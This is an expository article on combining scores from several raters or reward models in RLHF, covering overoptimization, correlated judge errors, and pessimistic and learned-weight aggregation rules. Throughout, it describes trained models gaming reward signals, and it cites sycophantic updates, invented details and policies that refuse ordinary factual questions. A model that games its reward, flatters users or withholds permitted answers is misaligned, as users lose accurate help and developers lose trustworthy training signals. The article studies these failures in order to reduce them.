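# Combining scores from several raters: pessimistic rules and learned reliability weights

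## Why several scores are combined, and two ways of doing it

A language model first learns to predict text. Its developers later adjust it to give the kinds of responses people want, and to do that they need a score for how good each response is. The score comes from a rater, which may be a person, a second language model acting as judge, or a reward model trained on people's preferences to score responses in their place. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

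Training often uses more than one rater. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI described training ChatGPT's models on reward signals from various sources and noted that the relative weights of these signals shape the models' behavior. Because training needs a single number per response, developers have to choose an aggregation rule, the formula that combines several scores into one. Almost any rule works when the raters agree, but when they disagree, the rule determines which response the model learns to give.

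### From comparisons to a reward model

People find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. Preference data therefore consist mostly of comparisons: a prompt, two responses, and a mark for the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard way of getting from there to a score, the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response to a prompt a hidden score r and assumes that only the gap between two scores matters:

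P(response 1 preferred to response 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. To build the reward model, developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the parameters to maximize the probability of the choices people made.

The formula contains only differences between scores, so the data cannot fix a zero point. Adding five to every score for a given prompt leaves the fit unchanged. This is harmless for a single reward model, since the ranking stays the same. But when several models score the same response, a minimum or median across them is meaningless if each model has its own zero for each prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point this out in *Helping or Herding?* and add a small term in training that pulls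 the sum of each pair's two scores toward zero.

### Optimizing a policy against the score

The policy is the model that developers train, or search, to obtain high scores. The simplest method is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy, but a larger n selects more strongly for high scores.

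Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. It writes responses, receives scores, and shifts its probabilities toward whatever scored well, over hundreds or thousands of small steps. Left alone, it can wander a long way from sensible text in pursuit of score, so developers normally subtract a penalty for distance from the starting model. The quantity to maximize is then

average score − β × KL(policy, starting model)

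where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models give every response the same probability and grows as the policy favors responses that the starting model rarely produced. A larger β keeps the policy closer to home. The same yardstick works for best-of-n, whose divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n: about 1.8 for n = 16 and only 4.5 for n = 256. Best-of-n is costly for how little it moves the policy.

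This is still done. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of training, includes reinforcement learning against a public reward model, with an added length penalty.

### Overoptimization

A reward model only approximates human judgment, and a policy optimized hard against it exploits its errors. At first, true quality rises with the reward model's score, but past some point the score keeps rising while true quality falls. This later stage is called overoptimization, and it is an instance of Goodhart's law (a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure).

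Observing overoptimization requires measuring true quality throughout training, and human labels are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as true quality. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used those labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score during training.

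The gold score followed d(α − βd) under best-of-n and d(α − β log d) under reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted to each curve (this β is not the penalty weight above). The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. The team fitted it on data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they extended n to 60,000. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores. Somewhat surprisingly, larger policies did not overoptimize more.

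In Gao and colleagues' runs, the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, regardless of the KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty, against proxies of about the same size. The gold score rose and then levelled off instead of collapsing, which they attribute to the penalty. The proxy score kept climbing, and by the end 41% to 66% of its gain had no counterpart in the gold score, so a lot of training effort was wasted even though the gold score did not fall.

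The gold model is a convenient stand-in for true quality, and the name "gold" doesn't guarantee that its scores are right. Wang and colleagues defined true quality as the average of two reward models, and *Rufus-Air* trains its policy against one of them. Wang and colleagues also checked their gold scores against language-model judges from an unrelated family, which agreed on roughly 85% of pairs. That agreement is high enough to show the pattern, but the gold model and the proxies could still share errors.

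The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes similar degradation in methods that train the policy directly on preference data, with no separate reward model.

### What is wrong with a rater's score

It would be natural to blame all this on noise. Gao and colleagues show why that is not enough. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high score then selects partly for luck, and the expected true quality of a response rises by only

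Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

for each extra point of score. If the two variances are equal, half of every point is real. Half is disappointing, but it is positive: more score always means more expected quality, and the curve never turns down. For it to turn down, the errors must behave differently, and the obvious candidate is an error that depends on what the response is like, because a policy can learn to produce more of that.

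Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, write the distinction into their description of a rater:

score = true quality + systematic bias + noise

Each rater's score includes a bias, which depends on the rater and the response, and random noise. Averaging over many raters shrinks the noise toward zero but does not change the average bias.

An accurate rater has a bias close to zero. A flattering rater gives high scores to pleasing responses whatever their quality. Ghasemi and Crowley's version, which they call sycophantic, rewards whatever confirms the policy's existing leanings. They give adversarial raters a bias of −C times true quality, so the score is (1 − C) times true quality. At C = 1 the score carries no information about quality, and above 1 it ranks better responses lower. They count lazy annotators who reward shortcuts as adversarial,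 even when there is no malice.

A strict rater that took three points off every response would still rank them correctly. Strictness causes trouble when the rater takes points off whenever a response commits to something specific, because a good, definite answer then loses a lot while a vague one loses nothing.

All of the milder types occur in practice. When training an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company said that the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. It began withdrawing the update three days after release. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports that public reward models can also favor agreement. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, answers agreeing with a user's mistaken view scored higher on average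 than answers correcting it.

Wang and colleagues' experiment produced something close to the strict type, as well as its opposite. They tested policies with questions about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, novels and the like. Policies trained against a proxy built on the Qwen model invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. Those trained against a proxy built on Llama invented far less, but left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. The two proxies had the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed either problem.

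### Two kinds of disagreement

Combining raters may help when each has blind spots and the blind spots differ. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained the same model on the same medical questions with the same grading criteria, changing only the language model that did the grading. The model scored 0.257 on a health benchmark before training and between 0.296 and 0.339 afterwards, depending on the judge. No judge gave the best results on every theme, which is a good reason to try combining them. Yet training on a plain average of two judges' scores produced a model that scored 0.307, while the better of the two alone had produced one that scored 0.338. So the way of combining matters, and the right way depends on why the raters disagree. They can disagree for two quite different reasons, which discussions of "ensembles" (several reward models or judges scoring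 the same response) often fail to distinguish.

One source of disagreement is estimation error. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on identical data with identical settings. Only the random seed differed, which changed the starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples. Such models learn from the same judgments but differ in how they score responses those judgments don't settle. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 models per task, varying the seeds of both pretraining and fine-tuning, and found that their accuracy on familiar data was nearly identical, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models from different pretraining runs were each used to pick the best of 16 responses, they chose differently more than half the time on summarization and dialogue.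 This kind of disagreement is useful because it identifies responses that the data give little basis for scoring.

The other reason is that raters differ in skill or motive. Liu, Shi and Sun note that annotators vary in expertise, attention, values and consistency, among other things. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, give an example from OpenAI. They took one reward model trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and another trained on the preferences of experts in the company's policies, then searched for written grading criteria that reproduced each model's choices. The criteria for the general users favored confident answers that accept the user's premise, with concrete output "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". The criteria for the experts penalized invented specifics. The prompts also differed between the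 groups, which may explain some of the contrast, but the contrast is hard to attribute to random variation.

One way to tell the two cases apart is to consider whether collecting far more data of the same kind would remove the disagreement. More data would shrink estimation error, and the reward models would converge, but it would not shrink a difference in motive. More clicks from people who enjoy agreement only give a more precise estimate of what those people click on. When one rater knows the subject and another does not, their disagreement is a poor reason to distrust the response, though it may be a reason to distrust one of the raters.

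The distinction is not perfectly clear-cut. Wang and colleagues' two proxies were trained on the same pool of comparisons, which resembles the seed experiments, but they still developed opposite tendencies because their pretraining differed. Neither could verify facts, so they might well make the same mistake on a well-phrased falsehood. No formula applied to the scores alone can detect a shared error like that.

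### Pessimistic rules and learned weights

Pessimistic rules lower a response's score when the raters' verdict is uncertain. They either take the lowest score (the worst-case rule) or subtract from the mean a penalty that grows with disagreement. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that the plain mean and the minimum are the two extremes of a single formula. Learned weighting still averages the scores but gives each rater a trust weight, estimated from how reliable that rater appears to be.

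The worst-case rule takes the lowest score, so it can be used without knowing which rater is right. Coste and colleagues observe that it is enough for one member of the ensemble not to overestimate. Learned weighting can use a good rater's high score, which the worst-case rule discards, but it has to identify the good rater first.

A small constructed example shows the difference, and later sections apply their rules to it. Five raters score three responses to the same question on a common scale. Response A is useful and correct, B is flattering and wrong, and C is vague and hedged.

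| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Accurate rater 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Accurate rater 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Flattering rater 1 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Flattering rater 2 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Strict rater | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Mean | 5.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Minimum | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Median | 6 | 3 | 4 |

B has the highest mean score, even though it is the worst response. Its average error is +3.4, nearly all of it from the two flattering raters. That puts it just above A, the best response, whose mean the strict rater lowers by a point. Taking the minimum removes the effect of the flattery, but the strict rater alone then sets A's score at 1, so C, the safest-looking answer, beats the more useful A. A policy trained on the mean would drift toward pleasing falsehoods, while one trained on the minimum would drift toward saying little.

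The median correctly ranks A first, but only because the flattering raters are a minority. If one accurate rater were replaced with a third flattering one who gave the same scores as the other two, the median for B would rise from 3 to 10, while the median for A would stay at 6.

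## Finding out how the raters err

The median gave the right answer in the constructed example only because the flattering raters were a minority, and the median itself can't confirm that they are. Every aggregation rule depends on a similar assumption. The mean works if the raters' errors cancel out. The worst-case rule works only if at least one rater does not overestimate the response, and an uncertainty penalty works only if the raters disagree where they are wrong. Learned weighting requires evidence of which raters are reliable, which is often just their agreement with the other raters. A developer who hasn't measured the errors is guessing which assumption holds, and none of them holds if the raters all make the same error.

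### Splitting an error in two

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what happens to different kinds of error when raters' scores are averaged. They first put all raters on a common scale and then write rater j's score for a response as

score_j = q + b_j + e_j

Here q is true quality, b_j is an offset that rater j applies to every response to the prompt, and e_j is the rest of the error, which varies between responses and averages zero. A strict rater that takes three points off every response has b_j = −3, which doesn't change how it ranks them. The harm comes from e_j, because a policy can favor responses for which e_j is high.

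Each rater's error on a response is the raters' average error plus that rater's departure from the average. Ignoring offsets, the five raters' errors on the flattering response B are 0, +1, +8, +8 and 0. Their average is the +3.4 already given, so the departures are −3.4, −2.4, +4.6, +4.6 and −3.4. The departures are the disagreement an observer sees, but they sum to zero and so don't affect the mean score. The average error stays in the mean score and adds nothing to the disagreement.

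Now suppose all five raters were misled by the flattery and gave B a 10. The average error would rise to +8 and the disagreement would drop to zero. B, the worst response in the table, would look like the safest to anyone who saw only the scores.

Afrin and Shihab put this into a simple model, in which each rater's error is a shared part c plus a private part u:

variance of the mean error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

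expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

J is the number of raters, and disagreement is the average squared distance of their scores from the mean score. The shared part appears only in the first line, so the mean can be reliable even when the raters disagree a lot, and unreliable even when they disagree little.

Raters with different offsets disagree about the score of every response, even when they rank the responses identically. The offsets should therefore be removed before disagreement is interpreted as uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models, calls centering the scores, as Eisenstein and colleagues do, a crucial step that practitioners often overlook.

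### How many raters an ensemble is worth

If every rater's error has variance σ², and the errors of two raters correlate at ρ on average, then

variance of the mean error = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J) = σ²/J_eff

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

J_eff, the effective number of raters, is the number of independent raters whose mean would be as noisy as the actual raters' mean. Five raters with an error correlation of ρ = 0.6 have a J_eff of 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6) = 1.47. Averaging them shrinks the typical error by 18% compared with a single rater, whereas averaging five independent raters would shrink it by 55%. Adding more raters with the same correlation hardly helps, because J_eff approaches 1/ρ, which is 1.67 here, as the number of raters J grows.

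Correlations of this order are common among language-model judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and their majority label counted as correct. The judges' errors correlated at 0.391 on average, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could raise that number only to about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the pairs. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected of nine independent judges of similar accuracy. The whole panel was 0.2 percentage points more accurate than its best member on this dataset, but 6.5 and 2.5 points less accurate on two others.

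Everyone errs more on difficult items, but this explains little of the gap between actual and expected accuracy. When Kohli simulated independent judges that also erred more on the pairs that divided the human annotators, this accounted for only 7% to 14% of the gap. A better objection is that some of the shared "errors" are probably defensible readings that the majority label counts as wrong. But a separate preference task, closer to what reward models do, still gave an effective number of 2.0.

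More accurate judges are not necessarily more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports that three judges built on GPT, Claude and Grok models were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 preference pairs, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. Choosing different providers made little difference. The average error correlation was 0.42 among frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Retraining a judge from another random seed raised the effective number of independent judges by only 0.11.

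Mixing strong judges with weaker ones did make the panel's errors more independent. The errors of frontier judges and small open-weight judges correlated at only 0.07, and adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges, J_eff, from 1.88 to 3.83. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the panel of three frontier judges. J_eff measures how much averaging helps relative to the members' own errors, so a panel of poor but independent raters can have a high J_eff and still do worse. Panels that take a plain average should be compared on σ²/J_eff.

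A single average correlation can also hide a faction, a group of judges who err together. Hossain and colleagues simulated one by altering the reference labels of 2,000 pairs, choosing judges with a bias toward responses in a particular position. With 20% of the labels altered, verdicts backed by at least three quarters of the judges were right only 79% of the time. The measured correlation among votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the implied effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, so the panel looked more independent even as it got worse. This can happen because errors correlate positively inside the faction but negatively between the faction and everyone else, which lowers the average. The full table of pairwise correlations is more informative because it shows the faction as a block of positive correlations. The two flattering raters in the constructed example are an extreme case, since their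 errors are identical on all three responses.

### What the scores cannot reveal

All of these correlations depend on knowing the errors, and therefore on knowing the right answers. It is natural to hope that enough scores from enough raters would make that unnecessary. Afrin and Shihab prove that they do not, and the proof takes one line. Choose any amount h, which may differ between responses as long as it averages zero for the prompt. Add it to the true quality of each response and subtract it from every rater's error:

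(q + h) + b_j + (e_j − h) = q + b_j + e_j

Every score is the same as before, and so is anything that anyone could compute from the scores, including the disagreement.

If all five raters give B a 10, B may be worth 10, or it may be worth 2 and the raters may share an error of +8. Telling these cases apart requires either an outside check or an assumption about what the errors look like. More scores from the same raters or better statistical methods cannot replace these.

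Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, assume that several hidden factors drive the judges' scores. One is quality, and the others are "confounders" such as length or style. They also assume that quality has the strongest shared effect on the scores. Their method estimates how the scores vary together and separates links between particular judges from factors that affect many judges. It then treats the strongest factor as quality and weights each judge by how closely it follows that factor.

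This worked well on fixed datasets. With 11 to 20 judges of modest size, one version of CARE had the lowest error on all six scoring datasets, on average 17% below the plain mean. One of the two versions also came first on five of six classification and preference datasets, but which one did better varied, and the gap could be large. On the SHP preference dataset, one version was right 69.5% of the time and the other 54.3%, which was worse than every competing method. The confounders CARE recovers are at least plausible. On a set of peer reviews, one of them had a correlation of 0.49 with review length.

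CARE's weak point is its assumption that the strongest factor common to the raters' scores is quality. If most raters respond more strongly to flattery than to accuracy, the strongest common factor will be flattery, and CARE will treat it as quality. Where this assumption may fail, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated examples to identify the right factor.

### What search can exploit

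Afrin and Shihab also bound how far best-of-n sampling can exploit the raters' average error (they write K for n). They assume that the error of the mean score has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. Then the mean score of the chosen response exceeds its true quality, in expectation, by at most

b + √(2v ln n)

where b is the raters' average offset for the prompt. The expected loss in quality, compared with the best of the n responses, is at most 2√(2v ln n). The offset drops out of this second bound because it is the same for every response.

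The bound grows slowly because the error distribution has thin tails. Each extra response is another draw from that distribution, and selection favors high draws, but very large errors are so rare that the largest of n grows only with √(ln n). Going from 16 to 256 responses multiplies the bound by about 1.4. For five raters whose errors have variance 1 and correlate at 0.6, v = 0.68 and, leaving offsets aside, the bound on overstatement is 1.9 for 16 responses and 2.7 for 256. With five independent raters it would be lower, at 1.1 and 1.5, but would still grow with n. Since √(ln n) is close to Gao and colleagues' distance d when n is large, the room for exploitation grows roughly in proportion to that distance.

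The bound is loose. In 120 simulated settings with normal errors, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the average loss in quality never exceeded 12% of its bound. A bigger concern is that real errors may not have such thin tails. Reinforcement learning moves a policy toward responses that the starting model rarely wrote, and the raters may err differently on those responses. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to searches that adapt to earlier scores, but only if the errors remain equally well behaved given the search's history so far. They note that repeated policy training can break this condition, so the bound is a better guide to best-of-n than to reinforcement learning.

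### Why one outside check is not enough

Outside checks make errors too. A common choice is a stronger judge outside the ensemble, used in the same role as Gao and colleagues' gold model. If this judge overrates a response by 2, all five raters appear to underrate it by 2. Independent noise with variance τ² in the check adds τ² to the variance of each rater's measured error and to the covariance of every pair, just as an error shared by all the raters would. The noise does not change how much the raters disagree with each other.

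Using a second check removes the artifact. The analyst computes each rater's error against each check, then takes the covariance between the two versions instead of the variance of one. Noise that affects only one check averages out, which leaves the raters' own covariance. In Afrin and Shihab's simulation, the true variance of the mean error was 0.625. With τ² = 1, the estimate was 1.626 with one check and 0.623 with two.

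This works only if the checks' errors are independent of each other and of the raters' errors. If both checks overrate the same responses, part of the artifact remains. A check that shares the raters' weakness is worse. If flattery inflates both the check's score and the raters' scores, subtracting one from the other cancels the shared error, so it doesn't show up in the measurement.

Good pairs of checks are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models, one built on Llama and the other on Mistral. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42. When at least one candidate answer was correct, one model ranked a correct answer first 73% of the time and the other 66%. On open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21, so at least one model must have been a poor guide to quality. The most credible pairs work by different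 mechanisms, such as an exact answer checker and a held-out judge.

### A certificate, and audits of real reward models

Afrin and Shihab use these ideas to construct a certificate, a guarantee about search that does not assume normal tails. The developer fixes the score range and the aggregation rule in advance, then samples two responses to each of m fresh prompts. For each check, the developer subtracts the check's score from the ensemble's score on both responses, then takes the difference between the two results to remove the prompt's offset. The developer estimates v by multiplying the two checks' differences for each prompt, averaging the products over prompts and halving the average. The developer then adds a margin for sampling error, which shrinks as one over the square root of m, and puts the total into Bernstein's inequality. This inequality limits how often a bounded quantity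 with a given variance can be large.

The mathematics is sound, but the method needs a great deal of data. On GSM8K, with m = 80, the median variance estimate was 0.017 and the margin was about 0.61. Afrin and Shihab tried 855 combinations, and in all of them the bound was no better than the trivial one given by the score range. They estimate that reducing the margin to the size of the variance would take about 100,000 pairs of responses.

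Their audits of real reward models are more informative. Four models from three families, scoring the responses of two small language models, counted as about 1.5 independent raters. With 32 responses to choose from, moving from one rater to these four reduced the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The loss in quality fell much less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. An ensemble can thus make scores less inflated without choosing much better responses. But these figures rest on a single held-out reward model, a kind of noisy check the paper warns about.

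Another audit used the exact answers to 120 GSM8K problems, with 32 candidate answers to each. With five raters, the plain mean selected a correct answer on 12 problems. The worst-case rule, an uncertainty penalty and weights chosen to minimize the variance of the combined error each selected one on 13. CARE did so on 11, and the rater that had looked best beforehand did so on 9. None of these differences from the mean is statistically reliable, and the model that wrote the candidate answers was so weak that only 3% of them were correct. Using several raters did help, since averaging all five selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a typical single rater.

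### How well disagreement predicts error

Many pessimistic rules use disagreement as a warning sign, so they depend on disagreement being larger where the raters are wrong. In an early test, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) found only a weak correlation between disagreement and error. Gleave and Irving trained ensembles of reward models on comparisons of summaries, starting every member from the same pretrained model. They treated the labels of another model, trained on all the human data, as correct. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, which explains about 13% of the variation. Using disagreement to choose which comparisons people should label next did no better than choosing at random.

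Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because they shared a pretrained model. Later work on ensembles whose members differ in pretraining supports this. *RewardUQ* compared several other ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, including ensembles whose members share most of their parameters to save compute, and no method was consistently best. The underlying model's size and whether it had already been tuned for scoring responses mattered more than the method. Larger models tended to be overconfident. The comparison measured only the quality of the estimates and did not test how much training would benefit from better ones.

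Asking a language-model judge how sure it is can mislead anyone trying to find its errors. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, gave a judge descriptions of 500 weighted three-sided dice and asked it to predict the results of 100 rolls. The judge's average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information about the weighting, but only 15 when the description gave nearly complete information and the judge's predictions were almost perfect.

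Some disagreement between judges arises because each judge is inconsistent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a judge scoring the same items repeatedly agreed with itself 86% of the time, while different judges agreed with each other 76% of the time. Having a judge score the same items repeatedly shows how much disagreement would remain if all the judges were copies of one model.

### What to measure

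Hossain and colleagues found that these measurements may not identify the best rule. They trained a classifier to recognize the pattern of errors in a set of verdicts and pick a matching way of filtering the data. It identified single patterns with 85% accuracy, but on mixed data it did no better than always using a plain majority. Measuring errors helps eliminate rules whose assumptions fail, but the remaining rules still need a direct comparison on trusted examples.

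The measurements below need several responses per prompt from the current policy, with an outside check on each response. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted labels, which is enough to detect strong correlations among mediocre raters. Accurate judges need a larger sample, because a judge that is right 92% of the time makes only about eight errors in 100.

- Score the same responses twice with the same rater. If the two sets of scores differ a lot, average repeated scores before drawing any conclusion from disagreement.
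- Compute each rater's average error on each prompt, and subtract it before taking minimums or measuring disagreement.
- Compare the size of the remaining errors across raters. If one rater is clearly more accurate, it deserves more weight and may even do better alone, as in two of Kohli's three datasets.
- Correlate the errors of every pair of raters and compute J_eff. A value near J means that the plain mean already removes most of the error. A value near 1 means that more raters of the same kind are a waste of money.
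- Look for blocks in the table of correlations. Raters that fail together should count as roughly one rater, especially before any rule that relies on a majority.
- Correlate disagreement with the size of the average error. An uncertainty penalty has something to work with if the correlation is clearly positive. If it is near zero, the penalty will lower the scores of good and bad responses alike.
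- Read the responses that all raters liked and the outside check rejected. Whatever these have in common, such as flattery or invented detail, is what the policy will probably learn to produce. Correcting it takes a different kind of rater or the outside check itself.
- Repeat the measurements as training proceeds, because correlations measured on the starting model's responses may not hold for the responses the policy has since learned to write.

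## Computing a pessimistic score and setting its strength

A pessimistic rule compares the scores that several raters gave the same response, so a given score has to mean the same thing from each rater. This is usually not true of reward models trained on comparisons, and it has to be fixed before the choice of formula matters.

### Putting the scores on a common scale

Suppose that flattering rater 1 in the constructed example is a reward model whose arbitrary constant for this prompt lowers all its scores by 10. It now scores A, B and C at −4, 0 and −6 instead of 6, 10 and 4. Its ranking doesn't change, and neither does the ranking by mean score, because every mean falls by 2. But this rater now gives the lowest score to all three responses, so the worst-case rule picks the one this rater scores highest, B, which is flattering and wrong. The variance of C's scores rises from 0.24 to 14.64,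 although only the arbitrary constant has changed.

Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this with their extra training term. Their training maximizes the average of

ln P(preferred response wins) − η(r⁺ + r⁻)²

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and the rejected response and η is 0.01. The first term depends only on the gap between the two scores and the second only on their sum. If the data call for a gap of 3, every model should therefore end up with scores near +1.5 and −1.5. Their printed equation has a plus sign before η, which would push the sum away from zero. *RewardUQ* has the sign right: it adds the term to a loss that training minimizes.

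Zero is now the midpoint between the two responses in the preference data. Models trained on the same pairs share that midpoint, at least for prompts like those in the data, but models trained on different pairs may not. A model trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is factually correct, has no free constant, so it needs no correction.

Another way is to subtract the same model's score for a reference response. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) used a canned refusal as the reference for harmlessness. For helpfulness, it used the 85th percentile of the scores of 64 responses per prompt, sampled from the starting model. This works on any trained reward model. If a model scores the reference too high or too low, however, all of its adjusted scores for that prompt shift, which is a reason to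 prefer a percentile of many samples to a single reply.

Neither method puts the raters' scores on a common scale. A one-point difference should mean the same thing in every Bradley–Terry model, but an overconfident model stretches its scores, and a language-model judge that grades from 1 to 10 uses a different scale. The rater with the widest spread will then account for most of the minimums and most of the variance. Dividing each rater's centered scores by their standard deviation over a common set of responses is a crude but usable remedy.

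### The simple rules

Write r₁ to r_K for the aligned scores that K raters give a response, μ for their mean and σ² for their variance. Coste and colleagues compare the mean with the worst-case rule and with an uncertainty penalty based on the variance:

penalized score = μ − λσ²

The worst-case rule treats underrating as harmless. The number of raters is a hidden setting, although Coste and colleagues count it as a major advantage that the rule has no setting to tune. Adding raters to improve accuracy also makes the rule harsher. If scores scatter normally and independently around the truth, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below it, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below.

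The variance penalty has an explicit strength setting, λ. It penalizes unusually high scores as much as unusually low ones, so a rater can lower the combined score by raising its own. Suppose λ = 0.5 and all five raters score a response at 3, for a combined score of 3. If one rater raises its score to 10, the mean rises to 4.4, but the variance rises to 7.84 and the combined score falls to 0.48. In general, raising a score lowers the combined score once that score exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2λ). A policy trained on this rule can therefore gain by making its highest rater score it lower. This is useful if that rater's score is inflated, but counterproductive if that rater is the only expert on the panel.

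Eisenstein and colleagues also try the mean minus one standard deviation, μ − σ. A standard deviation has the same units as the scores, so the rule ranks responses the same way if every score doubles, whereas λ would have to be halved. If the uncertainty is normally distributed, the true value has a 16% chance of falling below μ − σ and a 5% chance of falling below μ − 1.64σ.

One way to set the strength of a pessimistic score is to choose a confidence level. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) does this for best-of-n sampling, picking the response with the highest lower confidence bound. But the bound covers only estimation error, so it doesn't protect against biases in the comparisons.

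Researchers can test whether such bounds hold. *RewardUQ* converts them into bounds on the probability that one response beats another, groups similar predictions, and measures how far the average lower bound in each group exceeds the observed frequency. All the methods it examined this way had an average excess below 0.01. But a bound can pass this test by being needlessly low, so the test doesn't establish how much pessimism is worthwhile.

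A lower quantile is the score below which a chosen fraction of the distribution lies. With five raters, the 20% quantile is the minimum and the 40% quantile is the second-lowest score. The second-lowest score does not depend on how low the lowest score is. It still works when one rater underrates a good response or when up to three overrate a bad one, but it fails when two raters are too strict.

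Quantiles computed from only five scores are very coarse. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) instead trains one reward model to predict 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%. These quantiles describe how people's ratings vary, so a low score in the bottom quantiles means that some people would dislike the response, whereas disagreement among ensemble members usually means that there is little data. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) gives separate weights to the model's own uncertainty and to disagreement among simulated annotators, and scales both by λ.

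Wang, Nagpal and colleagues also use their reference scores in a rule for combining different qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Let Pⱼ = 1/(1 + e^−(rⱼ − refⱼ)), the probability, according to rater j's scores, that the response beats the reference. The combined score is the sum of ln Pⱼ over the raters. If the judgments are independent, this is the logarithm of the probability that the response beats the reference in every rater's judgment. In their example, one response has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 and another has 0.45 and 0.99. The two responses' raw scores add up to the same total, but the products of the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so the first response, which is good on both qualities, gets the higher combined score. Independence is less plausible when several raters score the same quality, because they may share an error, which the sum then counts several times.

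### An adversary who pays to distort the scores

Hahami and colleagues derive several of these rules from one idea. A response gets a probability distribution p over possible scores instead of a single score. For an ensemble, the simplest p gives each rater's score a probability of 1/K. They then imagine an adversary who replaces p with another distribution Q to make the response look bad, and who pays β × KL(Q, p) for doing so. KL is the same divergence that measures a policy's distance from its starting model. The pessimistic score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

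minimum over Q of [average score under Q + β × KL(Q, p)]

For an ensemble, Q is a set of weights q₁ to q_K that sum to one, so the total is

Σ qⱼrⱼ + β Σ qⱼ ln(qⱼ/pⱼ)

At the minimum, moving a sliver of weight from one rater to another cannot change the total. The derivative with respect to each weight must therefore be the same number c for every rater:

rⱼ + β ln(qⱼ/pⱼ) + β = c

Solving for the weights gives

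qⱼ = pⱼ e^(−rⱼ/β) / Z, with Z = Σ pⱼ e^(−rⱼ/β)

where Z makes the weights sum to one. The adversary thus multiplies each rater's weight by a factor that shrinks exponentially as the score rises. Taking logarithms, ln(qⱼ/pⱼ) = −rⱼ/β − ln Z, so the adversary's payment comes to −Σ qⱼrⱼ − β ln Z. Its first part cancels the average score under Q, which leaves

pessimistic score = −β ln Z = −β ln E[e^(−r/β)]

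where E is the average under p.

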